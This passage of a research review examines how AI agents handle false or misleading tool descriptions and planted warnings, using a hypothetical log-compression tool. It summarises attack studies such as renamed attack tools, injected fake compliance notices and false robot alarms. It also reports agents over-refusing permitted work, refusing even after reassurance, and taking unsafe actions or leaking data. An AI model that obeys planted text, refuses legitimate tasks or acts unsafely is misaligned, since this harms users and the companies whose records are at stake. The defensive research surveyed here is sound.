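*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller effect from changing the names of attackers' tools in an existing set of attacks on agents. Neutral names raised the attacks' success rate from 36.7% to 48.3% with GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing only the descriptions had no clear effect on either model, but the tools in that version kept their threatening names, which could still reveal the danger, so descriptions may still matter.

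Models react to single words in harmless requests too. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless requests that eight models had refused and replaced one alarming word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. A model that refuses because a word sounds alarming will stop some harmful tools but will probably miss those with unremarkable descriptions.

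### Other signs of danger

Models often have evidence besides the description, and they can infer a good deal from it. In *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), the user's instruction is harmless in itself, but the scene makes it dangerous to follow. For example, a user might ask a robot to put cold items in the fridge when one of them is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is for reagents. The user never mentions the danger, but a label, a laboratory record or the layout of the room reveals it.

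Six models did eleven such tasks, first as chat questions and finally by controlling a simulated robot arm. Counting cases where the model gave in after an operator insisted, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The increase came entirely from the three open models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

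Some current models can therefore infer a danger that nobody has pointed out and act on it fairly reliably. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had still flagged the hazard before acting. The figure fell to 55% in settings where the model acted in several steps, partly because Alt had less text in which to look for a warning.

A tool's inputs can also give an agent reason to doubt its description. A compression tool needs to know which files to compress, but it has no obvious use for a password or an outside address. However, Zhang and colleagues found in their security benchmark that agents usually supply unnecessary information without objection.

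Checking permissions can help identify a dangerous tool if it requests more access than its job requires. A weather tool that requests access to the user's files is suspicious however it is described. This check would not flag tidewell, which has to create compressed files in the log folder. On Linux and similar systems, permission to create files in a folder normally includes permission to delete them, so versions A and B would need the same access.

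The likely consequences of an error are a better guide in this case. If a model has information that the logs are irreplaceable, it has reason to check what happens to the originals when the description leaves this out, even if nothing suggests that the description is false.

### Reading risk from the network

Some researchers hope to catch dangerous tool calls by reading a model's activations before it acts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and another predicts whether the coming tool call carries low, medium or high risk. Before applying the probes, they broke the activations down into features that a person can inspect, so that an auditor could see what triggered a warning.

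The researchers assigned risk levels by groups of keywords. Looking something up is mostly low risk, creating or changing data is medium, and logging in, sending messages outside or running dangerous commands is high. The probe therefore learns to predict how risky a call's wording looks, and a harmful tool with innocuous wording could get a low rating. The researchers also found the risk probe less stable than the one for whether a tool is needed.

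A better probe would not solve the problem for tidewell, because versions A and B give the model the same text and so produce the same activations before the call. It could still help when a model's activations reflect a danger but the model is about to act anyway, as often seems to have happened in the experiments with openly harmful requests.

### Hazards that no model has learned about

All of these experiments use familiar kinds of harm. A model that reads about bleach, a Salmonella culture or stolen passwords can draw on what it learned in training, even if the prompt makes them sound harmless. No published test seems to use an invented hazard that the prompt makes sound harmless and that the model has no relevant knowledge about. This is the main gap in the evidence, because that is when a model depends most on the description.

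The existing results don't settle what such a test would find. Models might do much worse with an invented hazard, because nothing in the description would trigger a refusal. Or they might be slightly more careful with something they don't recognize, as Liu and colleagues' comparison of attacks through new and familiar tools weakly suggests.

A useful experiment could simulate an invented device with a harmful effect that nobody could guess from its name. One group of prompts would describe the effect accurately, another would leave it out, and a third would replace it with a harmless one. Half of the prompts in each group would also contain an indirect clue, such as an input that the stated function doesn't need. If models refused the device only when the description was accurate, they would be relying almost entirely on the description. If they hesitated more often when the clue was present,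 the increase would show how much they can work out for themselves.

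## Harmless tools and actions described as dangerous

In version C of tidewell, a page in the company's files wrongly describes the tool as destructive, and an agent that believes the page leaves the old logs uncompressed. This is over-abstention, an agent's failure to carry out a legitimate task because it wrongly judges the task risky or forbidden. In version B, where tidewell deletes the originals, believing the same page would have saved the company's records. The agent can't tell from the page which version it faces, so believing every warning will leave some legitimate work undone, and ignoring them all will do some damage.

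### Knowing when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one that it should decline, because a test with only harmless tasks would reward a model that never stops. The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, and the tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on a document and asks the agent to confirm that the approved version is from 2024. In the task the agent should decline, the company's registry lists 2025 instead. Asking the user for clarification counts as declining.

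An agent passes a pair only if it does the task it should do and declines the one it should decline, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline. When the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had read the evidence for stopping.

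Too little caution looks like the bigger problem in these results. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap: it scored 91.7% on the tasks it should do and 43.6% on those it should decline. A developer who saw these figures might well add an instruction to be more careful.

### A false notice and an instruction to be careful

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested what such an instruction does when a warning is false. The study took the harmless tasks from 63 AgentAbstain pairs and added a made-up notice to text the agent would read, such as the body of a document. The tools discarded the added text in 12 tasks, which left 51.

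The agent received a notice of an urgent compliance hold that prohibited it from publishing, sending or doing anything else with the item. The notice was marked as coming from an unauthenticated outside inbox and not checked against any official register. The company's own records did not change, so the right response was to carry on, after checking those records if necessary.

Three models did the tasks with the original prompt and again with an added instruction to be cautious, which told them to look for any sign of risk and, if they found one, to stop and report it to the user. The table gives the over-abstention rate, which here is the share of the 51 tasks that a model completed without the notice but failed with it. The last two columns show how many tasks each model completed without the notice.

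| Model | Over-abstention, original prompt | Over-abstention, told to be cautious | Completed without notice, original prompt | Completed without notice, told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |

With the instruction, Gemini failed 41 tasks that it had previously completed despite the notice. Its performance on ordinary tasks stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4's increase looks small partly because the instruction also made it fail more ordinary tasks. Of the tasks it could complete without the notice, it failed 31% when the notice was added under the original prompt and 58% when the notice was added with the instruction.

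Not all of these failures show bad judgment, because the developer had told the models to stop at any sign of risk, and the notice was one. Stopping to ask the user also counted as a failure, though many users would rather answer a question than discover that an agent had ignored a compliance notice. Xiao does not report whether the instruction also helped the models stop when they had good reason to, so the figures show only its drawbacks. The rates under the original prompt are perhaps more worrying, because the notice still stopped agents in 10% to 28% of the tasks even though it included a warning that it was unreliable.

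In one run with the instruction, DeepSeek wrote that the records listed the file as approved with no restrictions, but it still treated the notice as authoritative. In another, it checked the records and dismissed the notice. Like the agents that passed on false tool results, it could notice a contradiction and still follow the wrong source.

Xiao repeated the comparison on 16 tasks about writing and publishing documents. Over-abstention rose from 25% to 75% for DeepSeek and from 12% to 50% for Gemini, but stayed at 44% for GPT-5.4. Small differences in this study mean little because most conditions had only one run per task and GPT-5.4 also judged the answers.

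### Alarming words and plain facts

The notice's strong language may have mattered as much as its content. To test this, Xiao described the same risk in two ways in seven document tasks. The agent was supposed to stop in both versions. The documents were under a litigation hold, a restriction on material that may be evidence in a lawsuit. One version declared in capital letters that using the document was forbidden. The other only listed facts, such as that the file was an exhibit in an active case and appeared on a subpoena.

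DeepSeek stopped in all seven tasks when given the explicit warning and in none when given the facts. In one task, when given the facts, it emailed the document to every employee. GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time after the warning and 48% after the facts, while Gemini stopped 43% and 14% of the time. Only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant. With seven tasks, significance requires almost all of them to change in the same direction.

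In seven publishing tasks, only GPT-5.4 still stopped more often after the explicit warning, by 43 percentage points. The difference disappeared for DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini, though only by one task. The two versions also differed in more than tone, because the explicit one told the agent what not to do, which the agent had to work out for itself from the other. A litigation hold mainly obliges a company to preserve documents, so an agent could reasonably conclude that it may still email them.

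Still, the document results fit older findings that models refuse safe requests because of single words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a program. XSTest, a test from 2024, matches 250 safe prompts, many with this kind of misleading wording, to similar unsafe ones. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), the XSTest study identified lexical overfitting as a main cause of false refusals, meaning that models react to particular words rather than to what they mean in context.

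An unrelated alarming word can make a model refuse a harmless request. *Which Words a Model Fears* added one such word to the end of 20 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. It used ten words that moved the network's activations furthest towards refusal. Such words are mostly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes. The refusal rate rose 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it had apparently misread what the user wanted rather than just reacted to the word. A warning about a tool would use milder terms, such as "destructive", and might have a much smaller effect.

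### Over-refusal in 2026

In ordinary conversation, the leading models now rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, in a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the model refused none without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on the company's website. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles unsafe ones more safely.

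Older open models vary far more. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that 21 of them refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of the harmless prompts in a large collection. These rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful prompts. A model can evidently refuse harmful prompts without refusing many harmless ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones.

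Anthropic's figures leave out the separate filters that screen requests to Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one set of outside tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5, the system handed about 8% of the tasks to a weaker model. Another outside tester reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms, but still expects the filters to block some harmless work.

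Over-refusal is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,000 tasks that looked risky but that the user had authority to request, and matched each with a forbidden task that looked routine. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones. Claude Opus 4.8 acted safely on 99.9% of the forbidden tasks and completed 40.4% of the permitted ones.

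Some of the unfinished tasks may have been too hard, but refusal was probably the main obstacle for Qwen3.8-27B. It completed 37.1% of the permitted tasks, while an "uncensored" variant of the same model completed 90.2%. However, the variant acted safely on only 66.4% of the forbidden tasks, compared with 97.4% for the original. A more selective change, having a second model revise an agent's reasoning before each action, worked better. Across ten systems, it raised completion of permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on the forbidden ones by 5.4 points.

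### Checking a warning before obeying it

Xiao also tested Verify-Before-Abstain, a way for agents to check warnings. Records are labeled with their provenance, meaning where the text came from and who could have written or changed it. If a warning comes only from an unverified source, the agent is instructed to look for confirmation in official records, with a checking tool or in the content itself. It must stop if it finds any and otherwise carry on.

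The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed despite the false notice, in 15 document tasks and the 16 publishing tasks.

| Model | Documents, original prompt | Documents, cautious | Documents, verifying | Publishing, original prompt | Publishing, cautious | Publishing, verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% | 50% | 31% | 38% |
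| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% | 81% | 38% | 75% |

All three models did better with verification than with the instruction to be cautious, but the gains over the original prompt were small. DeepSeek completed three more document tasks and GPT-5.4 one more. In the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly worse than with no added instruction. Verification therefore seems most useful to a developer who would otherwise tell the agent to stop at every warning.

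Xiao supplied accurate labels in this test, but a real system would need a reliable way to produce them. When Xiao forged the label to make the notice appear authoritative, the models stopped in only 0% to 20% of the document tasks, because the official records still contradicted the notice. When Xiao altered the official records too, the models stopped in 93% to 100% of the tasks. Stopping was correct given the altered records, but anyone who can change the records can therefore block the work.

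A rule that discounts unverified warnings could also lead an agent to ignore a true one. To test this, Xiao put invented health details and identity numbers into documents, with an unverified note marking them as confidential. In seven document tasks, DeepSeek disclosed the details once with verification and never without it, and GPT-5.4 never disclosed them. In seven publishing tasks, disclosures went from three without verification to two with it for DeepSeek, from two to three for GPT-5.4 and from four to one for Gemini. Most of these differences amount to a single task and could be chance. But even with verification, the models leaked the details in six of the 21 publishing runs, although any reader could see they were sensitive.

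### Warnings about unfamiliar tools

Xiao's warnings concerned documents and what the agent might do with them, not the tools themselves. A false warning about a tool could well work the same way, especially if the model has learned nothing that contradicts it. However, the page in version C only describes tidewell as destructive and doesn't order anyone to stop. If the effect of wording found in the document tasks holds more widely, such a page would stop fewer agents than Xiao's notice did.

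Agents sometimes refuse to work with unfamiliar material even when nobody has planted a warning. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of research tasks for coding agents, some agents refused to edit their assigned files on the grounds that these might be malicious third-party code. The researchers then told the agents that the files were their own and that they should ignore internal system reminders suggesting otherwise, but Claude Opus 4.7 still refused in one run. Reassurance can even increase refusals, as *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found when a prompt cited legal authority for the request.

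*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) inserted short false alarms, some of them about equipment, into the transcript of what a simulated household robot hears. "Thermal runaway detected in motor" stopped the robot in 10.9% of cases, compared with 2.4% for a liquid spill on the floor. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to the robot's camera, which can show that there is no spill but not that the motor is cool. An agent can't see in advance whether tidewell deletes files either, so it might be just as vulnerable to a false warning. But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because a gas leak is also invisible and that alarm worked only 3.8% of the time.

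Two different alarms usually worked better than the same alarm twice. With GPT-5-Nano, two different alarms stopped the robot in 96.7% of cases, compared with 69.4% for a repeated alarm. Similarly, an agent that reads several differently worded pages warning against tidewell might treat them as independent evidence, even if they all come from one mistaken report.

Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-32B from which others had removed the safety training. False alarms stopped it about as often as they stopped the ordinary version (14.5% and 13.8%). At least in this model, the cause seems to be a general readiness to act on what it reads, which also leads models to accept false descriptions of dangerous tools. Telling the four models in the study to treat all audio as unreliable cut the average stop rate for the five most effective phrases from 67.6% to 11.7%, but the models'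 response to genuine hazards, as the study measured it, also fell, to below 7%.

A warning's effect may also depend on whether it comes from a document or from the tool. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool declined to answer questions that its sources could not settle. Three agents then rightly declined 83.7% of these questions, up from 24.4%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A tool's own warning could therefore stop some models but barely affect others.

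Xiao's method of checking is harder to apply to an unfamiliar tool. A real compliance hold would normally appear in the company's records, so its absence is good evidence that a notice is false. But the company may have no record of what tidewell does to the original files, and the tool's description doesn't mention them. An agent following Verify-Before-Abstain would find one unverified page, find nothing to confirm it, and run the tool. That would be right in version C, but in version B it would delete the logs. When a tool is new, one user's report may be the only true warning, so a lack of confirmation is much weaker evidence that the warning is false. The agent also has to consider how much harm each mistake would do. If it stops to ask, the company can compress its logs a day later, but if it deletes the logs, the company may not be able to recover them.

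## How much to trust a description, and how to check it

Whether to rely on a description depends on how likely it is to be false and how much is at stake. Suppose that relying on a true description brings a gain G, relying on a false one causes a loss L, and leaving the tool alone brings neither. If p is the chance that the description is false, relying on it pays on average when

(1 − p) · G > p · L, or equivalently L/G < (1 − p)/p

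For illustration, let p be 9.93%, the share of MCP tools in which Shi and colleagues found a mismatch. The right-hand side is then 0.9007/0.0993, or about 9. Relying on the description is worthwhile if the loss from a false one is less than about nine times the gain from a true one.

If a check caught 80% of false descriptions and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones (both rates are invented), then out of 10,000 descriptions it would pass 199 of the 993 false ones and 8,106 of the 9,007 true ones. The chance that a passed description is false would be 199/8,305, or about 2.4%, and the limit on L/G would rise to about 41.

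The check would also flag 1,695 descriptions, more than half of them (901) accurate. An agent that avoids every flagged tool gives up the benefits of using those tools. Even so, if the check is free to run, using it is better than relying on every description whenever the loss from an inaccurate description is more than about 1.1 times the gain from an accurate one.

A second check with the same error rates would raise the limit to about 184, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If both checks had a language model read the description, they would probably miss many of the same falsehoods.

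For tidewell, suppose compressing the logs saves the company $50 and losing the originals would cost it $50,000. The loss is 1,000 times the gain, and even three independent checks of this quality would raise the limit to only about 830. The company would need much better evidence or a way to reduce the loss.

### Why the average misleads

The 9.93% figure gives minor and serious mismatches equal weight. One tool in Shi and colleagues' collection returns the text of a document, as described, but also leaves a file of intermediate results on the disk, which is a nuisance at worst. Another is described as running database queries "safely", but it runs any command it receives and makes the changes permanent, so it could destroy a company's records.

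Most mismatches are probably closer to the extra file, but Shi and colleagues did not rate how harmful each one was. The nearest figure they give is that about 2.5% of tools have an undeclared side effect as their main problem. The limit before any check would be about 40 if only those tools could cause a serious loss, but it should be lower because a tool with a wrongly described function can also do serious damage.

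The calculation also assumes that an agent uses false descriptions as often as they occur in the collection. An attacker can break this assumption by writing a description that makes the agent choose the tool. In the earlier experiment with identical tools, added praise made two models pick a tool more than seven times as often. If every false description were seven times as likely to be chosen as a true one, about 44% of the tools an agent chose would have false descriptions, and the limit would fall to about 1.3.

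An attacker who knows the check can also keep rewriting a description until it passes. If the check then caught no false descriptions but still flagged 10% of the true ones, passing it would raise the chance that a description is false from 9.93% to 10.9%. A public average is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating careless errors, but a poor one for a tool that somebody may have written to deceive.

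### Ranking sources by authority

Developers can train or instruct a model to give some sources more authority than others. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's system message outranks the user's messages, which outrank text from tools. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, give instructions in tool outputs no authority by default.

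Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude contains a similar rule. Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information rather than commands. It should also judge how reliable the content is. For example, it may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more skeptical of unreliable websites.

These rules are mostly about whom a model should obey, and only Anthropic's advice about reliability helps it decide what to believe. Tidewell's description contains no instruction that a model could refuse, and the tool has no track record that would make it well established. Ranking the sources could help in version C if the model knew that the tool's developer wrote the description and an unknown employee wrote the warning. But in version B, the same ranking would favor the misleading text.

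Google's guidance on WebMCP shows how developers can apply a ranking. WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes it as still under trial and subject to change. In June 2026 security guidance, Chrome for Developers warns that websites may hide instructions in a tool's name, inputs or description, and recommends spotlighting, which means marking untrusted text and telling the model to treat it as data.

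The simplest form of spotlighting puts the text between special markers. This adds almost no overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can make the rest of the text look trusted. A more secure form encodes the text in Base64, which represents it with a limited set of ordinary characters. This prevents the attacker from inserting a recognizable marker but makes the text about 33% longer. The guidance gives no success rates for either method and warns that no safeguard inside a model can guarantee safety.

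It also recommends scanning descriptions for planted instructions and using a critic, a second model that compares each planned call with the user's request. The critic usually doesn't see the untrusted text, so the text can't mislead it. A critic should help when an agent is about to email a private file that nobody asked it to send. But if the user wants old logs compressed and the agent calls tidewell on the log folder, the call fits the request in both version A and version B.

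Under another of Chrome's rules, agents should assume that a tool changes something, and ask the user to confirm, unless its description or annotations clearly state otherwise. This helps when a careless developer writes nothing about side effects, but the rule is partly circular because it relies on the developer's own claims. A dishonest developer can avoid the confirmation by declaring the tool read-only.

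Even accurate information about a source may have little effect on whether a model adopts its claims. In the experiments with false search results described earlier, labeling a result as unreliable lowered the adoption rate by only about five percentage points.

### What MCP's rule on trust leaves open

Model Context Protocol (2025), the November 2025 edition of the MCP specification, states that descriptions of tool behavior, such as annotations, should be considered untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The application must also get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what each tool does before they authorize it. The corresponding warning in the July 2026 chapter on tools is narrower and mentions only annotations, though a tool's plain-language description can be just as wrong.

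The rule makes trust in a description depend on trust in the server, but it doesn't include a way to decide whether to trust the server. According to a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol, most clients trust a server simply because the user installed it. A company that runs its own servers has a better reason to trust them, since it can rule out most deception. It still can't rule out carelessness, because one of its developers could have written version B.

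The same post recounts an early dispute about whether annotations would be useful. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with information it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise was to call the annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

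Ignoring annotations entirely seems too strict. A dishonest server gains by declaring a destructive tool read-only, but it usually has little to gain by declaring a harmless tool destructive. A client can therefore ask for confirmation whenever an annotation marks a tool as dangerous, and disregard claims of safety from servers it doesn't know. The main drawback is unnecessary interruptions. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents already find confirmations disruptive and prefer to isolate their tools.

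Confirmation also works only if the user learns something from it. As of March 2026, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts. Under the specification, clients should show the user a tool's inputs before the call, which can reveal that private data is about to leave the computer. But for tidewell, the user would see only a folder name.

A tool's wording can mislead an agent even when nobody is lying. The W3C slide deck *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* discusses a user who only wanted to view a final shopping cart and an agent that misunderstood what a tool was for. The slides leave open whether the agent is responsible or the website should have tested its descriptions with different agents. A rule about trusted servers wouldn't help here, since the website may be honest.

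### Trying the tool in isolation

A trial run gives evidence about a tool's behavior that its description can't. To test tidewell, the company could copy some old and some recent log files into a disposable folder on an isolated computer and record a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they do. It would then run the tool and compare the folder with the record. Every original would still be there alongside the new compressed copies in version A, while the old originals would be missing in version B.

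The tool's reply would be the same in both versions, so the comparison has to cover the tool's surroundings too. A thorough test would also record network connections, changes outside the folder and any programs the tool starts. This takes time to set up, but the company can reuse the setup for other tools that run on its own computers.

Shi and colleagues recommend isolating tools whose behavior is uncertain or risky, but they did not measure how many false descriptions this would expose. The closest evidence is Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet by sending them requests and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. These were security flaws, such as ones that let an outsider insert database commands, so the result shows that live tests find real problems but not how well they would detect false descriptions.

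A clean trial is weaker evidence than a failed one. If a tool misbehaved at random in 5% of runs, 20 trials would all look clean 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would take 59 trials to reduce that chance below 5%. Misbehavior that occurs only under specific conditions is harder to catch. If tidewell deleted the originals only when the disk was nearly full, it would pass any number of trials on an empty disk. An attacker could also write the code to detect a test environment and do nothing harmful there.

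Testing a tool in isolation reveals less if the tool is remote, because its code runs on another company's computer. The user can see what the tool returns and whether local files have changed, but not whether the server stores or shares the data it receives. Using invented data keeps real secrets safe during the test, but doesn't show what the server does with data.

### Testing the documentation automatically

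*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for requests that an agent handles badly because of a tool's documentation. It builds on fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs to find ones that make software fail.

One part of ToolFuzz finds inputs that crash a tool, then asks a language model whether the tool's documentation appears to allow them. If so, the model writes a realistic user request that contains the input, and an agent tries to carry it out. For example, a map-search tool rejected queries of 100 characters or more, a limit its documentation didn't mention.

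The other part of ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers. A language model writes several requests that mean the same thing, such as "grocery store near San Jose" and "supermarket near SJ USA". If the documentation is adequate, the agent should make equivalent calls and get equivalent results. With the map tool, the supermarket request returned ten places and the grocery store request returned none. ToolFuzz flags a request only if the calls differ, the results differ and the agent's answer disagrees with the expected answer generated by a language model.

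In tests mainly on 32 public tools, this second part flagged 1,156 of 2,521 requests. The researchers checked the flagged requests by hand and found 622 real errors and 534 false alarms (46%). That is a lot for a developer to check, but two simpler methods, in which GPT-4o wrote the tests, had false-alarm rates above 90%.

Milev and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the documentation of three sets of tools, with and without the failing requests. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed.

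| Tools | Original documentation | Rewritten without failing requests | Rewritten with failing requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 30.1% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

The failing requests helped in every case, but for file management most of the gain came from the rewriting alone. The GitHub benchmark has only 54 tasks, so its differences amount to a few tasks. The agent was also weak by current standards, and a stronger one might need less help from the documentation.

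ToolFuzz has two drawbacks for a tool like tidewell. It looks for error messages and wrong answers, and version B produces neither. It also compares the agent's answer with a language model's answer without the tool. That works for grocery stores in San Jose, but a model has much less to go on when predicting the results of a technology it has never encountered.

A newer system, *ToFu* (2026), uses the tool's description and input schema to choose security checks, then runs the tool on generated inputs. It reports a violation when the tool accepts an input that a check has marked as dangerous. The language model only helps to select and adapt the checks, and fixed rules decide the result, so a persuasive description alone can't make a tool pass. But if the description omits an effect, the system may not choose the relevant check.

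### Pinning and signing

Pinning means storing an approved description, or its hash, and comparing it with what the server sends later. This would expose a rug pull. In *Why MCP security is different*, Schneider cites a 2025 Elastic Security Labs finding that most MCP clients didn't ask for approval again after a description changed.

The comparison is exact and takes little compute, but it has to include everything the model reads. Padilla's testing program requests a server's tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, then requests the list again. It compares the tools' names and a hash of each input schema. As described, this could miss a new sentence in a tool's plain-language description, and it would miss a change the server makes a week later. Padilla gives no separate figure for rug pulls, so the results don't show how often pinning would have caught one.

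MCP allows servers to change their tool lists, so many changes will be legitimate. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that servers notify subscribed clients of these changes. Every change to a pinned description requires another review, and a user who gets frequent requests may start approving them without reading. A client can avoid false alarms from reordered lists by pinning each tool separately, since the specification recommends a consistent order but doesn't require one.

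Signing a description adds evidence of its origin. The publisher uses a secret key to create the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the secret key's holder signed exactly that text. The MCP specification doesn't include a signature among the fields it lists for a tool, so a client and a publisher would need to arrange signing separately. They would also need a reliable way to link the key to the publisher. The name a server gives itself isn't enough, because the specification doesn't guarantee that server names are unique.

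Neither method shows that a description is true. Even if the developer of version B signed its description and a client pinned it, tidewell would still delete the logs. Pinning the code would at least prevent an update from silently replacing version A with version B. That is practical for a program installed on the company's own computers, but a client can't pin code that runs on a remote server.

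### Review by a registry

A registry, which lists tools for others to find and install, could check each tool once for all its users. Shi and colleagues suggest that registries require evidence that descriptions match the code, reject clear mismatches and label tools with known side effects. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, describe a working review process in their OpenTools project.

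OpenTools first scans a submitted tool's code without running it, looking for features such as network access, file changes and embedded passwords. A language model can then summarize the findings without access to the code. Next, maintainers run tests on selected tools, and one maintainer decides whether to accept the submission. Failures that users report later can become permanent tests.

Agents scored between 5% and 22% higher, in relative terms, with the OpenTools collection than with an older one. But the new collection had 42 tools and the old one had 13, so the comparison mostly shows the value of having more and better tools. Dang and colleagues did not measure how many false descriptions the review caught.

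The choice of scanner would matter a great deal for that purpose. Shi and colleagues compared their description-code detector, DCIChecker, with five other programs. The table shows how many cases each program flagged in two sets: 197 confirmed mismatches in real tools and 40 undeclared state changes that the researchers created.

| Program | Real mismatches flagged (of 197) | Created state changes flagged (of 40) |
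|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 192 | 39 |
| MCPDiff | 90 | 26 |
| Agent Scan | 50 | 12 |
| Bandit | 34 | 8 |
| MCP-Shield | 21 | 1 |
| Semgrep | 5 | 1 |

The comparison favors DCIChecker because the researchers picked half of the real tools from those it had flagged and half from those it had passed. Most of the other programs look for insecure code or planted instructions and were not designed to compare descriptions with code. But OpenTools uses Bandit and Semgrep in its scans when they are available, and they would probably miss most cases like version B. OpenTools' own scan also reports file changes, but tidewell has to write files in either version, so a reviewer would need to read the code or test whether the originals survive.

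The server a registry reviews may also differ from the one an agent later uses. Padilla points out that live servers can depart from their registry entries because of version differences or local settings. MCP also allows a server to show different tools to users with different access rights, so a reviewer might not see every tool a customer sees. And many servers don't last long enough to build a reputation. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later.

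### Limiting what a tool can do

Limiting a tool's permissions can reduce the damage from a false description, though it doesn't show whether the description is true. The database tool wrongly described as safe could do much less harm if its account could only read the data. The MCP blog post similarly distinguishes hints from guarantees. Anyone who needs to be certain that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or isolation instead of relying on an annotation.

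Versions A and B of tidewell need the same access to the log folder, so permission settings alone won't protect the originals. The company could let tidewell work on a copy of the folder, then compare the copy with the original before replacing anything. Or it could back up the logs first and keep the backup where tidewell can't reach it.

In the earlier example, tidewell would save $50 if the description was true and cost $50,000 if it was false. If a backup costs $10 and restoring the files takes $300 worth of work, the gain falls to $40 and the loss to $310, about 8 times as much. Running tidewell without a check would then save money on average, even at the 9.93% risk. However, the backup temporarily takes up the disk space that the company wanted to free up, and it helps only if someone notices the deletion before the backup is gone.

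A backup can't undo a leak of private data. The MCP post therefore recommends checking whether an agent's tools combine to create what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction and send private data to an attacker. Removing any one of them blocks this attack, even if every description is false. Because the agent's tools may come from several servers, reviewing each tool by itself can miss the danger.

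Guidance from Chrome for Developers applies the same idea to browsers, advising developers to let an agent interact only with websites relevant to the user's task. It also advises websites that offer tools to share them only with other sites they trust. These limits depend on someone correctly predicting what a task will need. If they are too tight, the agent fails at legitimate work, and if they are too loose, they offer little protection.

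Many people don't use such limits even when they are available. According to the MCP post, only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, though some of the others presumably need to make changes. Padilla found 687 tools on public servers that could run operating-system commands without any access controls, so a client can't count on the server to impose limits either.

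Permissions also can't stop a tool from misusing data it needs to do its job. The PDF converter in Shi and colleagues' collection was supposed to work on the user's own computer, so blocking its network access would stop the undisclosed upload and expose the false description. But an online converter has to receive the document, and no permission setting on the user's side can stop the company that runs it from keeping a copy.
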